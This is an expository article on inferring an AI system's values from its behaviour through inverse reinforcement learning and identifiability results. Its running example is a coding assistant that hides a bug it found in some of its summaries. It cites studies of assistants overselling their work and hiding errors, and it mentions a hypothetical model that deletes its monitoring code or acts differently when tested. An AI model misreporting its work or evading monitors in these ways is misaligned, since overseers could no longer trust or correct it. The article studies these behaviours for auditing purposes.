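# Inferring an AI System's Values from Its Behaviour

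## What it means to infer values from behaviour

Inferring an AI system's values from its behaviour means watching what the system does and working out what it favours. "Values" here means whatever in the system makes it favour some outcomes over others, and the term does not imply that the system feels anything. The inference has become a practical problem because companies now give AI agents long tasks and often have little besides the agents' conduct to judge them by. It is hard because quite different values can lead to the same action, and the same system can act differently when it meets the same situation twice.

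Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, a language model that writes and edits software, to add a feature and finish with a short summary of the work. The assistant writes the code, runs a final test and finds an error in its work before writing the summary. The programmer repeats the job until there are 100 runs, each with the same model, files and instructions. The assistant finds the error every time, but reports it in 73 summaries and omits it from 27. The runs differ only by chance, because a language model generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each at random from probabilities it computes at that step.

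At least four explanations fit this record:

- The assistant values honesty and sometimes slips. The 27 silences are lapses.
- It values looking successful and sometimes slips. Catching one's own bug usually looks competent, so reporting serves this aim too, and again the silences are lapses.
- It misreads the instruction. In some runs it takes "a short summary of the work" to mean a list of what it built, with no room for open problems.
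- It cares about honesty and about looking successful, sees a conflict between them here, and weighs them almost equally. Each run is close to a toss-up, with a lean towards reporting.

Mixtures of these explanations also fit. The idea that the assistant wants to stay silent but fails 73 times in 100 fits too, though it is strained. Ruling it out requires an assumption about the assistant's competence.

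The numbers above are invented, but the behaviour is familiar. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research based mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes assistants that oversell their work and leave out problems, yet typically admit that a job is unfinished when asked directly. The post tentatively calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from August 2026, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Its language-model judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions that came from a public dataset. One kind of overselling the judge looked for is the "unsurfaced error", in which the assistant's summary announces success and omits a failure that appears in its own tool output.

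### Policies, reward functions and planners

A *policy* maps every situation to the probability of each possible action. The 100 runs sample the assistant's policy in only one situation, this task with this bug, where the probability of a report seems to be around 73%. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action or outcome, with higher numbers for those the system favours more. In formal discussion, it represents the system's values. It may differ from the reward that engineers used in training, since a system can come out of training favouring something else.

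Between the two sits the *planner*, which is whatever turns values into actions, including the system's competence, mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat it as a function that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy:

π = p(R)

Here π is the policy, p the planner and R the reward function. An observer sees samples of π and wants to infer R without knowing p. The honesty and appearance explanations differ in what R rewards, while the misreading explanation attributes the problem to p.

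Most formal work has to assume some planner, and one popular choice is *noisily rational choice*, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational system picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value times a *consistency parameter*, β:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′))

V(a) is the value of option a, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available options a′. When an action has later consequences, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes in V(a) the rewards the agent can expect afterwards if it chooses well from then on. Suppose one option is worth 3 and the other 1. With β at 0, the system picks between them at random. With β at 1, it picks the better option about 88% of the time, and with β at 2, about 98%. The system always has some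 chance of choosing any option, but it makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

*Black-box access* means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, without its internal workings or training data. Outside evaluators often have only this level of access. Sources disagree about whether it includes the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says it sometimes does, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes the chain of thought as "gray-box" access, along with the probabilities from which a model draws its words. The difference matters in practice because a line such as "no need to bring this up", written before a summary that leaves something out, would give an observer a lead that the summaries alone would not.

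Conclusions about an AI system are weaker when investigators can only observe it from the outside. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, assigns lower confidence to such conclusions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only the ordinary query interface did not.

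### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. The observer first assumes a planner, usually perfect optimisation or noisily rational choice. For each candidate reward function, the observer then works out what that planner would do, compares this with the recorded actions, and keeps the candidates that fit or ranks them by how probable they make the record. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had in mind both machines that learn a task from demonstrations and the question of what reward a natural system is pursuing. AI safety researchers adopted the method as a way for machines to learn human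 preferences, which people find hard to write down but reveal, at least partly, in what they do.

The observed agent need not be human. The mathematics requires situations, actions and a record of which action followed which situation, and a language model supplies all of these. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, treat the prompt plus the text so far as the situation and the next piece of text as the action. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, more simply treat the prompt as the situation and the whole reply as one action. This is still a small line of work. In February 2026, *IR³* described the method's use for auditing language models trained on human feedback as limited.

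An AI system is in one way a much better subject than a person. Nobody can put a person through the same afternoon 100 times with a clean memory, whereas rerunning a language model is cheap. On the other hand, observers know less about its planner. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* warns that assumptions which work for humans may not carry over to models, and that it may not always make sense to credit a model with coherent motivations at all. (Whether a system's values are anything over and above patterns in its behaviour is a further dispute.)

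### When more data would help and when it would not

An observer can fail to find the values behind a record for reasons that call for different remedies.

The data may be too scarce. A hundred runs give only a rough estimate of a probability, and a true reporting rate of 70% or 76% could easily have produced 73 reports. The data may also cover too few situations. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference that a person can hold for a lifetime without ever getting the chance to act on it. Observing the system more often and in more situations addresses both problems.

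The data may also be noisy, so a single observation can mislead. The assistant may act against its values in a given run, or someone tallying the results may record a vaguely worded report as silence. Random noise of a known form averages out over many runs, so the observer needs more data but can still find the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that humans also make systematic errors, through loss aversion, forgetfulness or short planning horizons. An observer who assumes the noise is random is liable to read a repeated mistake as a preference.

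The remaining obstacle is that even unlimited data might not settle the question. A reward function is *identifiable* if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Someone who learns only the sum of two numbers cannot recover either number, however often they hear the sum. The honesty and appearance explanations may present the same problem. Suppose both imply a 73% chance of a report on this task. A million runs would establish the 73% very precisely but would not help us choose between the two explanations. Identifiability fails only in cases like this, where more than one explanation would remain even with unlimited data.

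Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour can leave its values ambiguous, a problem as old as the field. Ng and Russell write in their abstract that the same observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, and they call this a key issue even for the two of their algorithms that start from the entire policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, likewise say that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The observer can then predict every action and would learn nothing from further observation, but the values remain ambiguous.

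Identifiability depends on the kind of data and on the observer's assumptions. Runs of the one task cannot separate valuing honesty from valuing appearance, but runs of another task, in which a report would make the assistant look careless, might. An observer who knew the planner would have one fewer unknown. The data usually rule out many reward functions but leave a set that still fits, which is why Skalse and Abate speak of "partial identifiability".

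Papers sometimes conflate these obstacles. Bou and colleagues estimate a distribution over reward functions, and they sensibly separate uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty about the reward itself. They then add the data in rounds and count the narrowing of the distribution as a reduction in non-identifiability. Strictly defined, non-identifiability is the uncertainty that would remain however much data of the same kind was added, so the narrowing shows only that data had been scarce.

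In a rough experimental counterpart, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many queries each could make, how large it was and how much of the audited model's internals it could see. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A better auditor might get more out of the same data, so the result does not prove that queries could never be enough to catch this. It does show that how well extra data can make up for limited access varies a lot with the question.

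### Values, motives and capabilities

A *motive* is the consideration that produced a particular action, as opposed to the system's values in general. An assistant that values honesty may fail to mention a bug in one run because it believes the programmer already knows about it. Its motive in that case is little evidence of how much it values honesty. Starace and Soule (2025) point out in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* that one agent may help another out of altruism, because it expects something in return, or to build a coalition. In an everyday example from De Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains tuna.

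The meaning of "motivation" varies between papers. Starace and Soule use it only for standing drives for things such as wealth or safety. In the warning-shot post, it means a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts, which is closer to a value than to the motive for one action.

*Capabilities* are what a system can do, regardless of what it favours. An assistant cannot conceal an error it never noticed. In the example, the assistant is assumed to have found the bug, but with real records this is often the first thing to check. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages. After a failed stage, the agents showed no sign of noticing the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They did notice it in 50 stages, and repaired it in 34 of those. An observer who treated every silence in those transcripts as a choice would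 form a very negative and mostly wrong view of the agents' values.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* tries to separate mistakes from fabrication in its instructions to the judge. A false claim based on a misread test log is not rated as severe, while a test result with no source anywhere in the transcript counts as fabrication. Redwood Research concedes that for many of its examples, it is unclear how much of the fault lies in alignment and how much in capability.

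### What depends on the answer

All four explanations predict about a 73% chance of a report if the same task is run again. Their predictions differ once the situation changes. Suppose the bug now makes the assistant look careless, because it had skipped a check that the programmer asked for. If the assistant values honesty, it should keep reporting at about the old rate. If it values looking successful, it should mostly stop. If it was weighing the two aims almost equally, even modest additional harm to its image could make it stay silent in most runs. If it was misreading the instruction, looking careless should make no difference, but adding a sentence that asks for known defects should raise the reporting rate close to 100%.

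The right response to a harmful action depends on why the system took it. The warning-shot post describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was simply confused, perhaps trying to make the program run faster, a crude filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive measures. Although the deletion can look the same in both cases, the post classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if the system did harm without realising it.

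Observers also infer a reward function, even when a copy of the policy would be easier to get, because they want to predict behaviour in new situations. A policy records what a system does in the situations it covers, while a reward function, with a planner, yields predictions for others. Unfortunately, the ambiguity in the inferred reward function can make those predictions wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard assumptions about the planner, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred reward function in the environment it came from. They find no such guarantee for new environments.

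## Why different values can produce identical behaviour in a competent agent

Even an observer who knows everything a system would do cannot determine its values from that behaviour. This remains true when the system makes no mistakes and always takes the action that brings the most reward in the long run, and the observer knows this and knows exactly how the environment works.

In the formal results, an environment consists of *states* (the situations the agent can be in), the available actions, and *transition probabilities* (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state). A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later, and 8.1 two steps later. A flawless agent maximises the expected total of discounted rewards.

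### Reward functions that fit too easily

If an agent gets a reward of zero whatever happens, all its options are equally good, so anything it does is optimal. A reward function of zero everywhere therefore fits any possible record of behaviour.

Ng and Russell worked out which other reward functions fit. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

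(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. For each state, the left-hand side compares following the policy with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The inequality requires that this deviation never increases the expected total reward. R = 0 is always a solution, because it reduces the condition to 0 ≥ 0. Because the condition consists of inequalities, the other solutions generally fill a region of possible reward functions.

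Cao and colleagues point to a different degenerate solution, a reward function that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did in each state and for nothing else. This function fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why the agent acted that way.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing, from all the reward functions that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. The observer chooses this criterion, and there is no particular reason why the agent's values should meet it. Amin and Singh tried a version of this rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They gave the rule the agent's complete policy for one maze. Even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the rule, the largest error on any square averaged more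 than 5.

### What a new environment could reveal

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If someone adds the same constant to every reward, or multiplies every reward by the same positive number, the agent makes the same choices in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability*. They also include the all-zero reward function, because no number of experiments can rule it out. They prove that when rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment only if adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number can turn one into the other.

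They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, and a well-chosen new environment can remove it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a lower value on a square y that happens to lie on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, so y must be worth something to it. The choice also puts a lower bound on y's value. If the distances are exactly 11 and 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent stays where it arrives, then y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

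### Moving reward between moments

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how much ambiguity a single environment leaves about the reward function. Their answer rests largely on two ways of changing a reward function without changing behaviour.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s. It then changes the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′:

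R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, moving to a state L earns 1, and the next step, out of L, earns 0. Set Φ(L) to −10 and Φ to 0 everywhere else. Moving to L now earns 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, and leaving it earns 0 + 10 = 10. Before the agent moves, the trip is still worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. The original reward function describes an agent that likes arriving at L, and the new one describes an agent that hates arriving there and is very glad to leave, but both agents go to L in the same circumstances.

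The method works for any Φ. Each time the agent enters a state, the formula adds that state's Φ with a discount, and one step later it subtracts the same amount. Everything cancels except the Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

Potential shaping makes it harder to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Suppose a coding assistant values only delivering working code, which earns 1, and must first reach a "tested" state, which earns 0. Setting Φ to 1 for the tested state gives a reward of 0.9 for testing and 0 for the delivery that follows, so the assistant appears to value testing and be indifferent to delivery. But the formula also imposes a penalty of 1 for abandoning the tested code without delivering it. Rewarding testing without that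 penalty could change the assistant's behaviour, for instance by making it test code it does not intend to deliver. Potential shaping therefore does not make every set of values consistent with the agent's behaviour.

### Moving reward between outcomes

The other transformation applies when an action's outcome is uncertain. It raises the reward for some outcomes and lowers it for others, while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state, but "outcome redistribution" is more readable.

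Two agents can each toss a fair coin. One values heads at 2 and tails at 0. The other just likes tossing coins, so it values either result at 1. A toss is worth 1 on average to both, so either agent would take a sure 1.5 instead. As long as the coin stays fair, you can't tell the agents apart by offering them a sure amount in place of a toss.

If the coin is then bent so that it lands heads 90% of the time, a toss is worth 1.8 to the heads-lover, which now tosses the coin instead of taking the sure 1.5. The tosser still values a toss at 1 and takes the 1.5. The two agents already had different values, but the difference didn't affect their behaviour until the odds changed.

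### What a policy determines

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy exactly when potential shaping and outcome redistribution can turn one into the other, provided the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the consistency parameter β. They prove the same for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, the kind of agent that Cao and colleagues study.

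Cao and colleagues offer a simple count that makes the result less mysterious. They let the reward depend only on the state and the action, which leaves no room for outcome redistribution. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function then consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies 4 probabilities per state, but these must add up to 1, so only 3 are independent, which makes 30 in all. Ten numbers are missing, one for each state, just as Φ has one number for each state. They show that an observer can invent any long-run value v(s) for being in each state and still find exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy:

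R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Behaviour determines the first term on the right, and the observer can choose the rest freely.

A flawless agent gives away even less. Its policy, according to Skalse and colleagues, is compatible with every reward function under which the same actions come out best. Formally, R₂ fits as well as R₁ if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

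E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under R₁. E stands for the expected value over the next state S′, and Ψ plays the part of the long-run value of each state. The best actions must reach Ψ(s) exactly, and all the others must fall short, but it makes no difference by how much. (The theorem assumes that the agent takes every one of its tied best actions some of the time. An agent with zero reward everywhere would then have to use all its actions, so under this assumption the all-zero function no longer fits everything.)

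An observer cannot tell from a flawless agent's choices how far the other actions fall short of the best one. Offered something worth 3 and something worth less, a flawless agent always takes the 3, whether the alternative is worth 1 or 2.9. A noisily rational agent with β at 1 takes the 3 about 88% of the time when the alternative is worth 1 and about 52% of the time when it is worth 2.9, so an observer can learn about the size of the gap from how often it errs.

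Skalse and Abate prove that, except in an environment with a single state and two actions, there are always reward functions that share their optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. An observer who has watched an optimal agent choose its favourite option a million times may therefore be unable to predict what it will do once that option is removed.

### Which differences a change of environment exposes

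Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by noisily rational behaviour is harmless in the original environment. Their result does not cover other environments, where the effect of the ambiguity depends on what has changed.

Potential shaping stays harmless if only the transition probabilities change, since Φ still cancels along every path the agent might take. But if the discount factor changes, shaping can change which option the agent prefers. Suppose the agent that could move to L also has an option worth 0.8 straight away. With γ at 0.9, both reward functions make L worth 1, so the agent goes to L. With γ at 0.5, L is still worth 1 under the original function, but it is worth −8 + 0.5 × 10 = −3 under the shaped one, so the agent would go to L under the original function and take the other option under the shaped one.

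Under outcome redistribution, by contrast, every action keeps the same expected reward, so making the agent more or less patient reveals no difference in values. Changing the odds of the outcomes can reveal large differences, as in the bent coin example.

Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transition probabilities, however small and even in a single state, can separate two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well. In the worst case, the two are then as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows, which means they rank the available policies in opposite orders. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, provided the agent's actions affect where it ends up. Suppose, for example, that the coin pays an agent 4,951 for heads and costs it 4,949 for tails. A fair toss is worth 1 on average, so the observer cannot distinguish this agent from the tosser.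 If heads becomes one percentage point more likely, a toss is worth 100 on average to this agent.

That effect requires implausibly large rewards. If the observer has reason to believe that no outcome has a reward below 0 or above 2, the same one-percentage-point shift can change the expected value of a toss by at most 0.02. The theorem describes what the data alone guarantee. A modest assumption about the size of rewards can make the inference from a nearly fair coin quite safe, but that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

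More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, so predicting behaviour in a new setting requires a further criterion for choosing between them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses this problem.

### Outcomes that are never on offer

The same problem arises without any mathematics. Two purchasing agents might weigh price, quality and delivery time in exactly the same way, but one also strongly wants its employer's main competitor to go bankrupt, while the other does not care. If no order that either agent could place affects the competitor, they will always place the same orders. Both are perfectly rational, and an observer who studied every purchase could not detect the difference in their values.

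Skalse and colleagues show formally that an observer who sees only what an agent does from its normal starting states learns nothing about the rewards in states the agent cannot reach. If the agent is flawless, the observer learns almost as little about states it could reach but avoids, only that going there is not worthwhile. A noisily rational agent would eventually enter those states by mistake and show how it behaves there.

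Agents with different values can also behave identically when they have no chance to learn more. Suppose one grant-making agent values health and education in the ratio 60 to 40. Another thinks only one of the two matters, and gives health a 60% chance of being the one. If neither can find out more, they fund the same projects. A conclusive argument that education is the one that matters would lead the uncertain agent to put all its money into education, but wouldn't change what the other agent funds.

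### Whether varied environments solve the problem

One objection is that an evaluator can watch an agent in more than one environment. They can bend the coin, move the walls, or put the competitor within reach. This is a good objection, because in theory such changes can reveal many differences in values that don't show up in a single environment.

Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's values by setting the transition probabilities at will. The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in permanently. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. By adjusting α, the experimenter narrows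 down the point where the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1% of the scale, fewer than 30 would be enough.

Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to suppose that anyone has this much control over an agent's surroundings, but two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward function up to an added constant if they differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors and the agent's randomness has the form the proof assumes. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether the environments differ enough. They combine the transition probabilities and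 discount factors of both environments into one matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (the number of independent constraints it contains) is one less than twice the number of states. The test is less reliable when the probabilities are only estimates, because a tiny error can change the rank. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two environments barely pass, small errors in estimating the policies can turn into large errors in the reward.

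Rolland and colleagues also prove that sometimes an agent's values can't be identified from its behaviour in any number of environments. Suppose that part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. An agent that values sunshine then behaves exactly like one that values rain. The agent's choices may depend on the weather, and the weather may follow different patterns in different environments, but the agent can't affect whether it receives a bonus for sunny days, so the bonus never changes its decisions. Stock-market fluctuations are another of their examples. A small trading program that values a falling market, quite apart from its own profits, trades just like one that values a rising market. The difference would start to affect their trades if the programs grew large enough to move prices.

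The positive results also depend a good deal on assumptions about the form of the reward. Amin and Singh assume that it depends only on the state, while Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume that it depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues allow, then no change in the transition probabilities can reveal potential shaping, and only a change in the discount factor can. Evaluators can easily give a coding assistant different files, tools and instructions, but they have no direct way to change its discount factor.

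An example from Skalse and Abate shows how hard the remaining ambiguity can be to remove. Only one action in one state is rewarded, and it can lead to either of two places. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the first place and 0.5 for the second, and the other swaps these values. Both functions rank all policies in the same order whatever the transition probabilities, because the best plan is always to take that action as often and as soon as possible. A flawless agent's behaviour would therefore never reveal which place it prefers.

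Finally, all these methods assume that the agent keeps the same values from one environment to the next and understands each environment as well as the observer does. An AI system that recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response could break the link between environments that the proofs rely on. The data offer a partial check. In the setting that Cao and colleagues study, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments either determines the reward function up to a constant or fits no reward function at all. If none fits, the observer knows that at least one of the assumptions is false.

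## Why values cannot be separated from mistakes without assumptions

A flawless agent's behaviour leaves its values ambiguous, but it still rules out many reward functions, and observing the agent in a well-chosen new environment can rule out more. These inferences depend on knowing how the agent turns values into actions. An observer who doesn't know this has to infer the values and the mistakes together, so each of the coding assistant's silences could be a mistake or could reflect its values.

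Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about this problem in humans. Their argument assumes only that the agent has a policy, so it applies equally to AI systems.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* with a policy π if p produces π when given R, so that p(R) = π. Even complete knowledge of the policy can only rule out incompatible pairs.

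This doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function, including R.

So 73 reports in 100 runs are compatible with an assistant that values only semicolons, as long as its planner is bad enough at getting them. Observing the assistant in more environments doesn't help either. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that the planner can take the environment into account and still ignore the reward.

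(The theorem deals with policies that choose one action in each situation, whereas the assistant's choice varies by chance. A footnote extends the result to pseudo-random policies. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so we can treat the seed as part of the situation. The assistant then reports the bug for about 73% of seeds.)

The ambiguity would matter less if one course of action served every candidate reward function tolerably well. Suppose someone wants to do what the agent values but doesn't know its reward function. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between what it earns and what the best policy would have earned:

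Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn under R, and V(π, R) is what π earns. For every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy this person follows, there is a reward function under which the regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Its proof pairs each reward function with a mirror image that replaces each reward r with 1 − r. Suppose a task has 10 steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and the best policy earns 10 while the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 6 under the original earns 4 under the mirror image, so its regret is 4 in one case and 6 in the other. The safest policy earns 5 under both, so its regret is still 5 out of a possible 10. *On Avoiding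 Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a smaller example. If only one of two states is valuable and nobody knows which, the best anyone can do is alternate between them and lose half of the attainable value.

One referee who reviewed a draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS 2018 thought this part added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

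### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Countless curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. This preference, known as Occam's razor, might also seem to favour sensible explanations of behaviour over contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By this measure, some explanations that tell us nothing useful about an agent are among the simplest available:

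- The agent values nothing. Its reward function is 0 everywhere, and its planner is indifferent, which means that it produces the observed policy whatever the reward function.
- It values doing whatever it does. Its reward function gives 1 to the action that the policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. Its planner is greedy and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
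- It hates doing whatever it does. Its reward function gives −1 to the action that the policy takes and 0 to every other action. Its planner is anti-greedy and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The three explanations above are simple because each can be built from the shortest program that specifies a compatible planner and reward function. Applying that planner to that reward function yields the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest compatible explanation, sensible or not.

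A sensible explanation is also easy to reverse. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed planner with the reversed reward function produces the same policy, and describing it takes only two more minus signs.

Suppose that, under the honesty explanation, the coding assistant is noisily rational with β = 1 and values reporting the bug at 1 and staying silent at 0. It would then report the bug about 73% of the time. An assistant with the opposite values would report it equally often if its β were −1, meaning that it chooses worse options more often than better ones. The 27 silences are mistakes under the honesty explanation, but under the reversed one they are the only runs in which the assistant did what it valued.

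All the explanations in this table fit the 100 runs. They differ on which runs went wrong and on what the assistant would do if it kept its values but stopped making mistakes.

| What it values | Its planner | Mistakes in the record | Reports per 100 runs without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the bug | Usually picks the better option | The 27 silences | 100 |
| Staying silent | Usually picks the worse option | The 73 reports | 0 |
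| Nothing | Follows the observed policy regardless | None | Any number |
| Doing whatever it does | Always picks the best option | None | 73 |
| Not doing whatever it does | Always picks the worst option | All 100 runs | 27 |

### How much of this is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three degenerate pairs are compatible with any policy. They also prove that these pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that reversing a pair barely changes its complexity, but only for a "reasonable" programming language. Such a language can express basic operations, like negation or picking the largest number, in very little code, though how little is a matter of intuition.

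"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The evidence it offers is mostly qualitative. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers can change how much they will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also depends on judgements that behaviour doesn't settle. Americans and Indians explain the same conduct in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe that turns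 behaviour into values.

A reader can accept all of this evidence and still reject the conjecture. A complicated explanation can be the shortest way to generate a policy if the policy is complicated too. Suppose human behaviour comes from a set of desires and a flawed planner. The shortest program for the behaviour might then consist of those two parts, and the degenerate explanations, built from the same program, would be slightly longer. The extra information about biases needn't add any length. Similarly, physicists can use laws and starting conditions to work out what would have happened under other conditions, and those laws and starting conditions may still be the shortest description of what did happen.

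The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A strict ranking by length might still put the sensible version ahead, by the length of two minus signs. A small difference can matter a lot, since the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. But which version is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. In a language that describes all planners as minimising costs, the reversed version could be shorter. The NeurIPS referee also worried about the size of the constants and asked for upper bounds on them, but later found the authors' defence of the complexity assumption convincing.

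Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. Nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, so this is a gap in the formal argument. But the gap doesn't show that Occam's razor can pick out the sensible explanation, because anyone who chooses a language to make that explanation short has already decided that it is sensible.

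Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs seems to count against the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy once for every available action. But the indifferent planner doesn't have to do this, and the greedy planner can avoid it too if it is allowed to read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't rule out the agent that values nothing, because its reward function is about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

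### Ruling out the absurd

An obvious objection is that the reversed explanation is absurd. It requires an agent that reliably defeats its own aims, such as an assistant that wants to hide bugs but reports 73 of them by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that we should reject such explanations, but they argue that the observations can't justify doing so, because they fit equally well either way. They use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, when those beliefs go beyond what observation could teach. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. The paper compares the problem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be.

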